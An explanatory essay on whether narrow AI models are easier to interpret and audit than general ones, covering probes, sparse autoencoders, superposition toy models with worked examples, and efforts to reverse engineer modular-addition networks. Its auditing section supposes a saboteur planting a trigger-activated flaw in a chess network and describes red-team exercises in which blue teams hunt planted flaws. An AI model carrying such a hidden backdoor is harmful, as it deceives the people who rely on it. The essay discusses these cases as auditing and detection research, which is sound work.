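# Are Specialist AI Models Easier to Interpret and Audit than General Ones?

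## What is being claimed when a specialist model is called easier to interpret?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit the data. Developers choose the data and the procedure, but nobody writes down the steps that the trained network carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the parameters. A specialist model is a neural network whose training data and outputs stay within one domain, such as chess positions or protein sequences. A general model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from many domains and is used for many tasks. Some researchers expect the internal workings of specialist models to be easier to understand, and therefore expect these models to be easier to audit,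 which means checking them for flaws or ruling out a suspected flaw.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) write in *On the creation of narrow AI* that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically" than general ones. They list this among several possible safety benefits, along with fewer dangerous capabilities and properties that are easier to verify. They hedge the claim about understanding with "may" and cite two reviews of the field for it. Their own experiments concern how to make narrow models, not how to interpret them.

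Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, come closest to supporting the claim that specialist models are easier to interpret. They write that small models trained on specialised mathematical or algorithmic tasks let researchers reconstruct the learned algorithm more fully, while work on large models tends to explain one narrow behaviour at a time. But they are referring to toy models, such as a network that only does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). They also criticise "streetlight interpretability", the habit of testing methods only where conditions are easiest. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, never state the claim outright. The closest they come is to say that some goals, such as monitoring a model for a single kind of behaviour, might require understanding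 it only over a narrow range of tasks. That applies to narrow questions about any model, whether general or specialist.

The citations make the claim plausible but don't establish it. Michaud and colleagues add their own reason, the hope that however complex a network's computation is over all its data, the part it performs on any one task may reduce to something simpler, perhaps a short program.

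Advocates of "tool AI" make a similar argument, though mostly about control. GreaterWrong's online glossary entry *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky and defines it as AI built to be used as a tool, without goals of its own. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. This definition does not require the AI to be narrow. *Engineering the future*, a 2025 chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre published by Keep The Future Human, does mention narrowness, giving the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable". Aguirre also proposes composite systems whose parts work together in ways people can monitor and understand, though he allows that some parts may be black boxes. Michaud and colleagues' source on tool AI is Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, which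 contrasts AI progress spread across many services with self-improvement inside "opaque, unitary agents".

Relins and Birks (2026) make the most detailed case about auditing in their work on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They argue that narrow systems made accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability tractable. If a model produces only a risk score or a face match, an evaluator can count its errors, break them down by ethnicity or age, and vary one input at a time to see which drives the result. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related case for language models confined to one field, such as structural engineering. It claims that general models can hardly match their reliability and traceability at comparable cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), general models are hard to test thoroughly because their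 inputs and outputs are open-ended and people use them in so many unanticipated ways.

All of this could be true even if a specialist's internals were as hard to understand as a language model's. Relins and Birks accept that a trained model, narrow or not, seldom contains rules that a person could read off. A bounded task makes a model easier to test from outside, whereas Michaud and colleagues are discussing what happens inside it.

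### Inside a chess network

Suppose a network receives a chess position and gives each legal move a score. Black's king is on g8, shut in by its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a rook on e1, the e-file is open, and no black piece can defend the back rank, so moving the rook to e8 is checkmate. The network gives this move its top score, and a researcher wants to know how it computed that score.

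The position passes through layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations, written as a vector $h$ with $n$ entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean one such number, taken after the layer has multiplied its inputs by weights, added up the products and passed the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, such as trapped kings and bishops on long diagonals. A neuron that was high exactly when a king is trapped on its back rank would be easier to interpret.

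The usual unit of analysis is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for properties that people can interpret, while Bereska and Gavves use it for the basic units of the network's representation, whether or not anyone has a concept for them. If features are interpretable by definition, then saying that a model's features are readable tells us nothing about the model, and we need to ask how much of the network's activity they cover.

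One way to look for a feature is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from the activations. Chess players label some thousands of positions according to whether a king is trapped, and the probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

matches the labels, where $p$ is the estimated probability of a trapped king and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is then a candidate for the trapped-king direction. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in $h$, and no more than that. Trapped kings are often castled kings, so the probe may have picked up castling, or the network may carry the information along without using it to choose moves. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly treat probes as a source of hypotheses. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label.

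A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, itself a direction in activation space; $f_i(h)$, which is zero or positive, is the strength of that entry for this input; and $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the layer has dimensions ($m > n$), because networks seem able to store more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. A common training objective is to minimise

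$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, pushes most of the strengths to zero. For the mating position the sum might contain one large term for an entry that is active when kings are trapped and another for an entry that is active when a rook has an open file. Researchers name the entries by looking at the positions that activate them most, and such a name is a guess until someone tests it. Whatever the sum leaves out, $h - \hat{h}$, may also be something the network uses. (A transcoder is a close relative that imitates what a layer computes, predicting the layer's output from its input.)

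To test whether the trapped-king direction affects the network's output, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. If Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead, the king can escape to h7, so the rook move gives check but not mate. The researcher records the activations for this second position, copies their trapped-king component into the network's run on the original position, and predicts that the score of the rook move will fall. If it does, the feature has a causal role; if it doesn't, the name may be wrong, or the network may reach the move by another route. Interventions like this can mislead, since an edit may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

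A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In the example, an open-file feature and a trapped-king feature might feed a mate-threat feature in a later layer, which raises the score of the rook move. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual checks on a proposed circuit: how faithfully it reproduces the whole network's behaviour, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether parts outside it also matter.

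### Four meanings of "interpretable"

In its weakest sense, "interpretable" means that something in the network is readable. A researcher who has found and tested the trapped-king feature can fairly claim this, even if they understand almost nothing else the network does.

A complete account of a network would cover every part. *Interpretability*, a 2021 research prompt by Chris Olah for the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests several ways to tell whether someone has such an account. They could say what every neuron or feature does and show, layer by layer, that the weights build each one from those before it. Alternatively, they could explain every parameter, or write a working copy of the network by hand from their theory alone. For the chess network, this last test would mean setting the weights of a strong player by hand, using only a description of how it plays.

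Sharkey and colleagues emphasise prediction. They define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Someone who understood the chess network well enough to predict it could look at a position that is new to the network and name its move, or at least know when it will overlook a back-rank mate. A complete account of the network does not guarantee this ability, because a person may know every rule of a calculation with a billion steps and still be unable to predict the result without running it. A rough account may predict well on average but fail in the rare endgames that somebody is worried about.

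An auditor can confirm a flaw more easily than rule one out. Suppose a saboteur has trained the chess network to give away its queen whenever a certain pawn formation appears. An auditor can expose the flaw with one suspicious feature and one position that confirms the suspicion. Ruling it out requires showing that no such trigger exists anywhere in the network, which a long list of harmless features doesn't prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions using interpretability both to identify risks and to argue that a model is safe. The strongest form of the safety argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) is that no dangerous reasoning happens anywhere inside the model. Its weakness is that the tools may be too coarse to detect such reasoning. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for something less absolute, a "brain scan" with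 a high probability of catching a wide range of problems.

Olah cared most about the flaws that nobody thinks to test for, and explained why polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make them harder to find. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will probably conclude that the model is biased. But if the first neuron responds to wheels, women and trees, and the neuron it excites responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't be sure what the connection means.

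### Narrow, weak and small

A chess network and a frontier language model differ in breadth of tasks, capability and usually number of parameters. These properties can vary separately. A chess engine can be narrow and far stronger than any human player; a small language model is broad and not very capable; a network for modular addition is narrow, limited and tiny. Bereska and Gavves observe that small models on specialised tasks permit fuller analysis, but those models are low in all three properties, so the observation can't show which one makes the analysis easier. In his prompt, Olah asked separately whether networks become less polysemantic as they grow larger, as their training data becomes more varied, or as it becomes harder. If more varied data did make neurons less polysemantic, breadth would help interpretation, contrary to the claim that specialist models are easier to interpret.

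The word "specialist" also covers both networks trained from scratch on a single domain and general models adapted to one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites DeepMind's Alpha systems as examples of using scale to learn one domain deeply. Far more often, as Michaud and colleagues note, developers start from a general model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on material from the domain, or prune it by deleting the neurons and other components that the domain seems not to need. Distillation, where a small network learns to copy a larger one's outputs on the domain, falls between training from scratch and adaptation. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* describes a growing preference for adaptation because it costs less.

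The difference matters to an auditor because a fine-tuned chess tutor still has all the parameters of the language model it came from, and may still be able to write a phishing email. Pruning makes a model smaller, but the remaining parts may still serve other tasks. Relins and Birks warn about a cruder version of the problem, in which a tailored application makes the general model inside it look like a purpose-built tool. Without further evidence, a result about a chess engine trained only on chess does not apply to these systems.

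### What would settle it

The cleanest test would compare two networks with the same number of parameters and the same strength at chess, one trained only on chess and the other on chess, text, code and images. Two teams, one per network, would get the same tools and the same amount of time. The claim that specialist models are easier to interpret would gain support if the chess-only team explained more of its network's activity, and still more if its explanation better predicted the network's moves in positions chosen after the team had written it. A test of auditing would also need planted flaws, as in an exercise Amodei describes, where a red team introduced a problem into a model and blue teams tried to identify it. Some networks should have no planted flaws, so that finding nothing is sometimes the correct result.

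Even when a specialist and a general network are matched in size and chess strength, the general network must fit its other knowledge into the same number of parameters. If a team finds it harder to interpret, crowding may be as much the reason as breadth. Giving the general network more parameters would reduce the crowding, but the two networks would then differ in size. A convincing case would need several such comparisons.

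The claim would be weaker if the advantage disappeared when specialist and general models were matched for size and strength, or if specialists had more readable features but their behaviour was no easier to predict from them. It would also be weaker if specialists became harder to interpret as they grew stronger, even while staying just as narrow. Successes on toy tasks are weak evidence either way, because researchers often choose those tasks for being easy to analyse. An audit of a specialist also has to do better than ordinary testing. If the auditors could have found the queen giveaway by playing a few thousand games, the specialist was easier to check, but interpretability contributed little.

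## Why might a narrow domain make a network readable, and why might it not?

The simplest argument for specialist models is that a narrow domain contains fewer concepts. In chess, 768 yes-or-no facts record whether each of the six kinds of piece, in each colour, is on each of the 64 squares. A handful more record castling rights, en passant and whose turn it is. A language model learns from text about nearly everything, including people who are rarely written about. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that language models have learned facts about several members of the team that wrote it, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (words and word fragments). With fewer concepts, a network may have room to represent each one separately, and a researcher has fewer to find.

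A chess network also receives every position in the same format. A white rook on e1 is always encoded in the same place, so a researcher can move one pawn, as in the back-rank example, and know exactly what changed in the input. Text doesn't allow this control, because one fact can be worded in many ways and one word can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that some neurons in language models that seem polysemantic are responding to inputs that share a word form. For example, a neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may only be responding to the spelling. Counts of polysemantic neurons in language models may therefore be too high, an error that doesn't arise in chess networks because their input contains no words.

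A short program can also identify many chess concepts across millions of positions, such as whether a king is in check or a rook stands on an open file. Researchers can then train probes without human labellers and check a proposed name for a feature against an exact definition. This is harder in language, where no program reliably decides whether a paragraph is sarcastic. But even in chess it works only for concepts that somebody has defined precisely, and players would struggle to write a program that decides whether "White has the initiative".

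A fixed format and computable labels make the researcher's work easier but don't change what is inside the network. Only having fewer concepts to represent might change the network itself, and whether it does depends on how networks use the space they have.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built very small networks to study superposition. They generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features, which nobody does for a real network. Each input $x$ is a list of $m$ feature values. A value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $n$ numbers, with $n$ smaller than $m$, and then reconstruct it:

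$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$ and adds a constant bias $b_i$. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. If feature $j$ is also active and its direction overlaps with $W_i$, some of feature $j$'s value leaks into the result for feature $i$, which is called interference.

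Training minimises a weighted reconstruction error:

$$L = \sum_{x}\sum_{i} I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, a stand-in for how much the feature would help with a real task.

In one experiment, the networks had five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five however rare the features were, because without it, interference always adds at least as much error as representing an extra feature removes.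 The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a negative bias lets the network remove small positive interference as well.

### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions and five equally important features, each active in 5% of inputs, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. A slightly idealised version is easy to work through by hand. Label the features A to E around the pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart, and let every direction have squared length $\ell$. If A is active with value 1, it contributes $\ell$ to its own read-out, $\ell\cos 72°$ to those of its neighbours B and E, and a negative amount, $\ell\cos 144°$, to those of C and D. For A to come back as exactly 1 and its neighbours as exactly 0, we need

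$$\ell + b = 1, \qquad \ell\cos 72° + b = 0$$

which gives $\ell = 1/(1-\cos 72°) \approx 1.447$ and $b \approx -0.447$. The table shows each feature's value before the ReLU, with the final output in brackets.

| Feature | Only A active | A and C active | A and B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 (1) | −0.171 (0) | 1.447 (1.447) |
| B | 0 (0) | 0.447 (0.447) | 1.447 (1.447) |
| C | −1.618 (0) | −0.171 (0) | −1.171 (0) |
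| D | −1.618 (0) | −1.171 (0) | −2.789 (0) |
| E | 0 (0) | −1.171 (0) | −1.171 (0) |

With one active feature, the network recovers the input perfectly, although it has only two numbers in which to store five possibilities. With two active neighbours, it reports both, somewhat too strongly. But when A and C are active together, both vanish from the output and B, which is absent from the input, appears in their place. (The single-feature recovery is exact only at full strength. At half strength A comes back as 0.276, so a network trained on features of varying strength settles on a compromise.)

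This arrangement causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently in 1% of inputs. About 49 inputs in a thousand then contain at least one active feature, and about one in a thousand contains two or more. The pentagon's average squared error is about 0.0013. A network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three has an error of about 0.03, roughly 23 times as much. If each feature is instead active half the time, the pentagon's error is about 1.5, twice the other network's.

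The average may be the wrong measure for an auditor. The one input in a thousand that produces a phantom B could be the one that matters, and an attacker can search for it. Elhage and colleagues constructed small perturbations that exploit interference and found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them when superposition formed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once a small classifier had one dimension for every class.

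Overlap can also make probe results misleading. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative one. As the features become rarer, a ReLU read-out recovers almost all of their variation, but the best linear probe never explains more than half. So a weak result from a linear probe doesn't show that a concept is missing from the network.

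### What narrowing the domain changes

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They found that the total number of features hardly mattered once it was far larger than the number of dimensions. Sparsity determined how many features the network stored per dimension, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number stored. This weakens the argument that a specialist network is easier to read because its domain has fewer concepts. If chess alone offers far more useful patterns than a layer has dimensions, adding cooking and case law may change which features the layer stores without increasing their number.

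Suppose a specialist network has 500 dimensions and 20,000 useful features, each active in one input in a thousand, while a general network has 10,000 dimensions and 400,000 equally rare features. Both store 40 features per dimension. On average, 20 features are active at once in the specialist and 400 in the general network. If the features' directions are random, the squared overlap between any two averages one divided by the number of dimensions. The squared interference when reading any one feature is therefore about 20/500 in the specialist and 400/10,000 in the general network, or 0.04 in both. By this measure, the specialist is just as entangled as the general network, despite its narrower domain. It gains an advantage only if its domain has few useful features relative to the network's dimensions, or if those features are active so often that the interference from overlap outweighs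 the benefit of storing more of them.

Breadth can still increase crowding in a network of fixed size. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that training one architecture on several unrelated tasks makes its neurons more polysemantic. General networks may also mix unrelated features, because in the toy experiments, features that never occurred together tended to overlap, which did no harm. A general network has a great many such pairs, such as a pinned bishop and a burnt onion. A narrow domain probably has fewer, though chess still has some, since a castled king behind unmoved pawns hardly ever appears in a bare king-and-pawn ending.

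When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two groups of features, with features in the same group occurring together, it represented those within each group at almost right angles, and the overlap fell between groups. If real general networks do the same, someone who studies a general network only on chess positions may see almost no superposition, and a chess specialist would lose much of its advantage. Elhage and colleagues warned against relying on this for safety, since a safety claim has to hold for every input the network may receive, including inputs unlike its training data. This is less of a problem for a specialist, which is only intended for a narrow set of inputs, but a user can still give it a position that no game would produce.

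Crowding is also uneven within a network. In the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), each feature gets a share of a dimension, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each feature gets two fifths. Features that are important enough get a whole dimension, unimportant ones get nothing, and when the data is sparse, some in between have to share. A researcher studying a chess network might therefore find clean features for check and material, while rarer patterns, where an unnoticed flaw is more likely, stay mixed together.

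Narrow training data also does not always produce a capable specialist. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to determine whether the number of ones among selected bits is odd. A compound task of 16 bits consisted of four subtasks of four bits each. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the compound task when the training data included the subtasks, but none of 40 did when it contained only the compound task. The researchers call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad body of text. Where the effect does occur, though, a strong specialist has to learn more than its final task alone.

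### Mixed neurons without crowding

Polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature, so they don't prove superposition. In a network with two features and two neurons, both neurons are easy to read if each feature has its own. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so anyone who knew the angle could undo the rotation.

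Training tends to align features with neurons only where something distinguishes individual neurons, usually a nonlinear function that acts on each one separately. The running vector that a transformer (the design behind most language models) passes from layer to layer has no such function. There is therefore no reason to expect its individual entries to be readable, whether the model was trained on protein sequences or on the whole web.

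A neuron can also come to represent several features by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Even there, the random starting weights sometimes led several features to share a neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes how noise and regularisation (penalties that keep weights or activations small) can also align several features with one neuron early in training, an overlap that further training reinforces. Neither process depends on how broad the domain is.

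Michaud and colleagues saw something similar in networks that had almost every advantage claimed for specialists. The inputs were 24 bits long, a formula gave the correct answer, and the researchers knew that the task consisted of two separate families of subtasks, each with its own compound task. Yet the trained networks had dense connections with no obvious structure. When the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one compound task, the networks often kept some ability on the other. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Two copies of the same specialist could therefore differ a good deal in how easily their tasks can be separated.

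*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and neither does success with sparse autoencoders, which can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model. They also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. Less superposition is therefore only one possible reason why a chess network might have more readable neurons than a language model.

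### How many features a layer can hold

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be if a simple linear read-out is to recover every feature to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$. Let $m$ be the total number of features and $k$ the largest number active at once. A width $n$ proportional to

$$\frac{k^2 \log m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

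is enough, and for a fixed error the researchers proved that no arrangement can do much better.

This width is enough to keep the total interference below $\varepsilon$. If each active feature leaks at most $\mu$ into the read-out of another, then $k$ of them together leak at most $k\mu$, so $\mu$ only has to be below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in a wide layer are nearly at right angles, and keeping every pair's overlap below $\mu$ takes a width of about $\log m/\mu^2$. Substituting $\varepsilon/k$ for $\mu$ gives the formula.

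The required width depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. Going from ten thousand features to ten million multiplies the width by 1.75, whereas doubling $k$, the number active at once, multiplies it by four. This is a problem for the claim that specialists are easier to interpret, because most of a general model's features are inactive on any given input, while a sharp chess middlegame may involve dozens of attacks, pins and pawn weaknesses together. However, the result assumes the best possible arrangement of features and covers even the worst combination of active ones, so it doesn't tell us which arrangement training will produce. A less restricted read-out could also need only a width roughly proportional to $k$.

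The time needed to examine a network's features grows in proportion to their number. Because the required width grows logarithmically, a layer that holds ten million features may be less than twice as wide as one that holds ten thousand, but the list of features takes a thousand times as long to read. A shorter list would make specialists quicker to check, even if their features are as crowded as those of general models.

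Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. In the chess example, the network has to combine a trapped king with an open file to get a mate threat. *Spectral Superposition* and Shi and colleagues report bounds that Adler and Shavit (2024) proved for tasks of this kind. To compute $m'$ such combinations, a network needs at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons and $m'\log m'$ parameters. The number of stored features can grow exponentially with width, while the number of computed ones grows no faster than roughly the square of the width. These bounds apply to an architecture that must handle any task in a large family. Shi and colleagues note that one particular function may need far fewer neurons and parameters. A specialist with a well-structured task could therefore still be simple inside.

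Overlap also affects the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that play no useful part in the computation and exist only because directions overlap. The paper describes them as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of how a model works in general. A researcher could have a correct list of every feature in a crowded chess network and still not know which connections between them matter.

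### Crowding and performance

Superposition seems to make networks better at their tasks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a variant of the toy model at many widths. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower error. When the network stored all the features with overlap, its error was inversely proportional to its width for a wide range of feature frequencies. They also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In these models, the part of the error that depends on model size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91, so doubling the width nearly halves it.

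These measurements don't transfer directly to specialist models. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every token. A language model must fit more than fifty thousand tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most. A protein model that chooses among some twenty amino acids can give each its own direction and have most of its dimensions left over. But little follows from this about the intermediate layers, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure, as Shi and colleagues point out.

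The link between superposition and performance matters when specialists are built to be smaller and cheaper, which is a common reason to build them. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. A specialist built this way would be narrow and efficient, but the superposition would probably make it harder to read.

Developers can also train a network to be less tangled. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, reduced superposition whatever the data looked like. Michaud and colleagues gave their tangled networks extra training on one compound task, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. The connections became sparse, and the researchers could then remove the other task cleanly. Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition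 from their toy networks by penalising activations, but this increased error, and they thought that doing the same in a competitive language model would significantly hurt its performance. They expected a small reduction in superposition to do almost no harm, because a network already at its best trade-off loses very little from a slight move away from it.

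## How completely has any specialist network been reverse engineered?

The best candidate for a completely explained network does only modular addition. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, said that they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm. Their network was a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and a little over 225,000 parameters, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

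### Addition by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described works like a clock face. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, the frequency, the number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the remainder comes for free because a full turn leads back to the start. Two identities from school trigonometry do the work:

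$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

The last step gives each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder.

For example, 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 when the modulus is 7. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is about 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and the number 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The table shows the scores when the network uses one frequency, and when it adds up the scores from two or three.

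| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=1,2$ | $k=1,2,3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.500 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.500 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.500 |

Extra frequencies widen the gap between the right answer's score and the closest wrong answer's. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, which leaves almost no room for error. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

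Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the network. The network produces more than 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer, and a sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of their variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the network's loss (its error on the training measure) rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output hurt performance badly. The loss fell by 70% when they kept only those five frequencies, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise.

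They also used the explanation to look back over training. They tracked the five frequencies and saw the addition algorithm forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. Testing outputs alone could not have revealed this. But they learned which frequencies to track from the finished network, and they wrote that they couldn't predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

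### Was the explanation complete?

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks seemed to add in a different way. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input position contributes, and others with attention fixed at a constant. They found that the networks with ordinary attention used the method above, which they named the Clock. The networks with constant attention used the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

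The direction of the average reveals the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The score therefore picks up an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

In the example with modulus 7 and $k=1$, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 2. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average falls at the centre and the sum is lost. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting a Pizza network down to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the inputs, as expected from the algorithm. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle works at differences where the others fail. An auditor would want to predict failures from a network's mechanism in this way, although this network failed only after the researchers had removed some of its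 circles.

There was also a gap in the middle of both explanations. Nanda and colleagues had described what enters and leaves the layer of 512 neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked that step by running every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked it out for the Pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own offset $\phi$, and the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Summing over the neurons approximates an integral, as if each neuron contributed one thin rectangle under a curve:

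$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is the Clock's score again, up to a constant.

Yip and colleagues then asked how much this explanation could guarantee about the network's accuracy. They tried all 3,481 possible inputs and found that the network's sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. When they used the weights without running any inputs, they could prove only that the difference was below 48% to 70%. An auditor would have to rely on such a proof for a network with too many inputs to try. Even though researchers know this network's algorithm down to individual neurons, the proven bound was more than ten times the actual error. The explanation also fitted some copies of the network better than others. Of 151 copies trained with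 different random seeds, 100 had the same main frequency going into and out of every neuron, which is one of the patterns the explanation relies on.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the split between Clock and Pizza was a mistake. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves only the right one. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found the Pizza's flat disc even in the Clock example that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that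 the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

That conclusion may need revising. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of Zhong and colleagues' tests to networks with a modulus of 31. The test measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.17 for a Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network, and the new networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990. But Clock-like outputs don't prove that a network uses the Clock method. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted their Pizza network's outputs better than the Pizza formula did, because weaker waves at twice the main frequencies made up for the Pizza method's weakness on some inputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also shows that each formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial outputs built from the other, so a good fit alone can't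 show which method a network uses.

Researchers agree on the circles, the handful of frequencies and the rough form of the output, but they disagree about how the network gets from the circles to the output. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still listed how a trained network uses its circular features among the questions to answer, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) described modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. Whether "fully" is right depends on how detailed an account one wants. Getting this far took several groups years, even though a programmer could do the network's task with one line of code.

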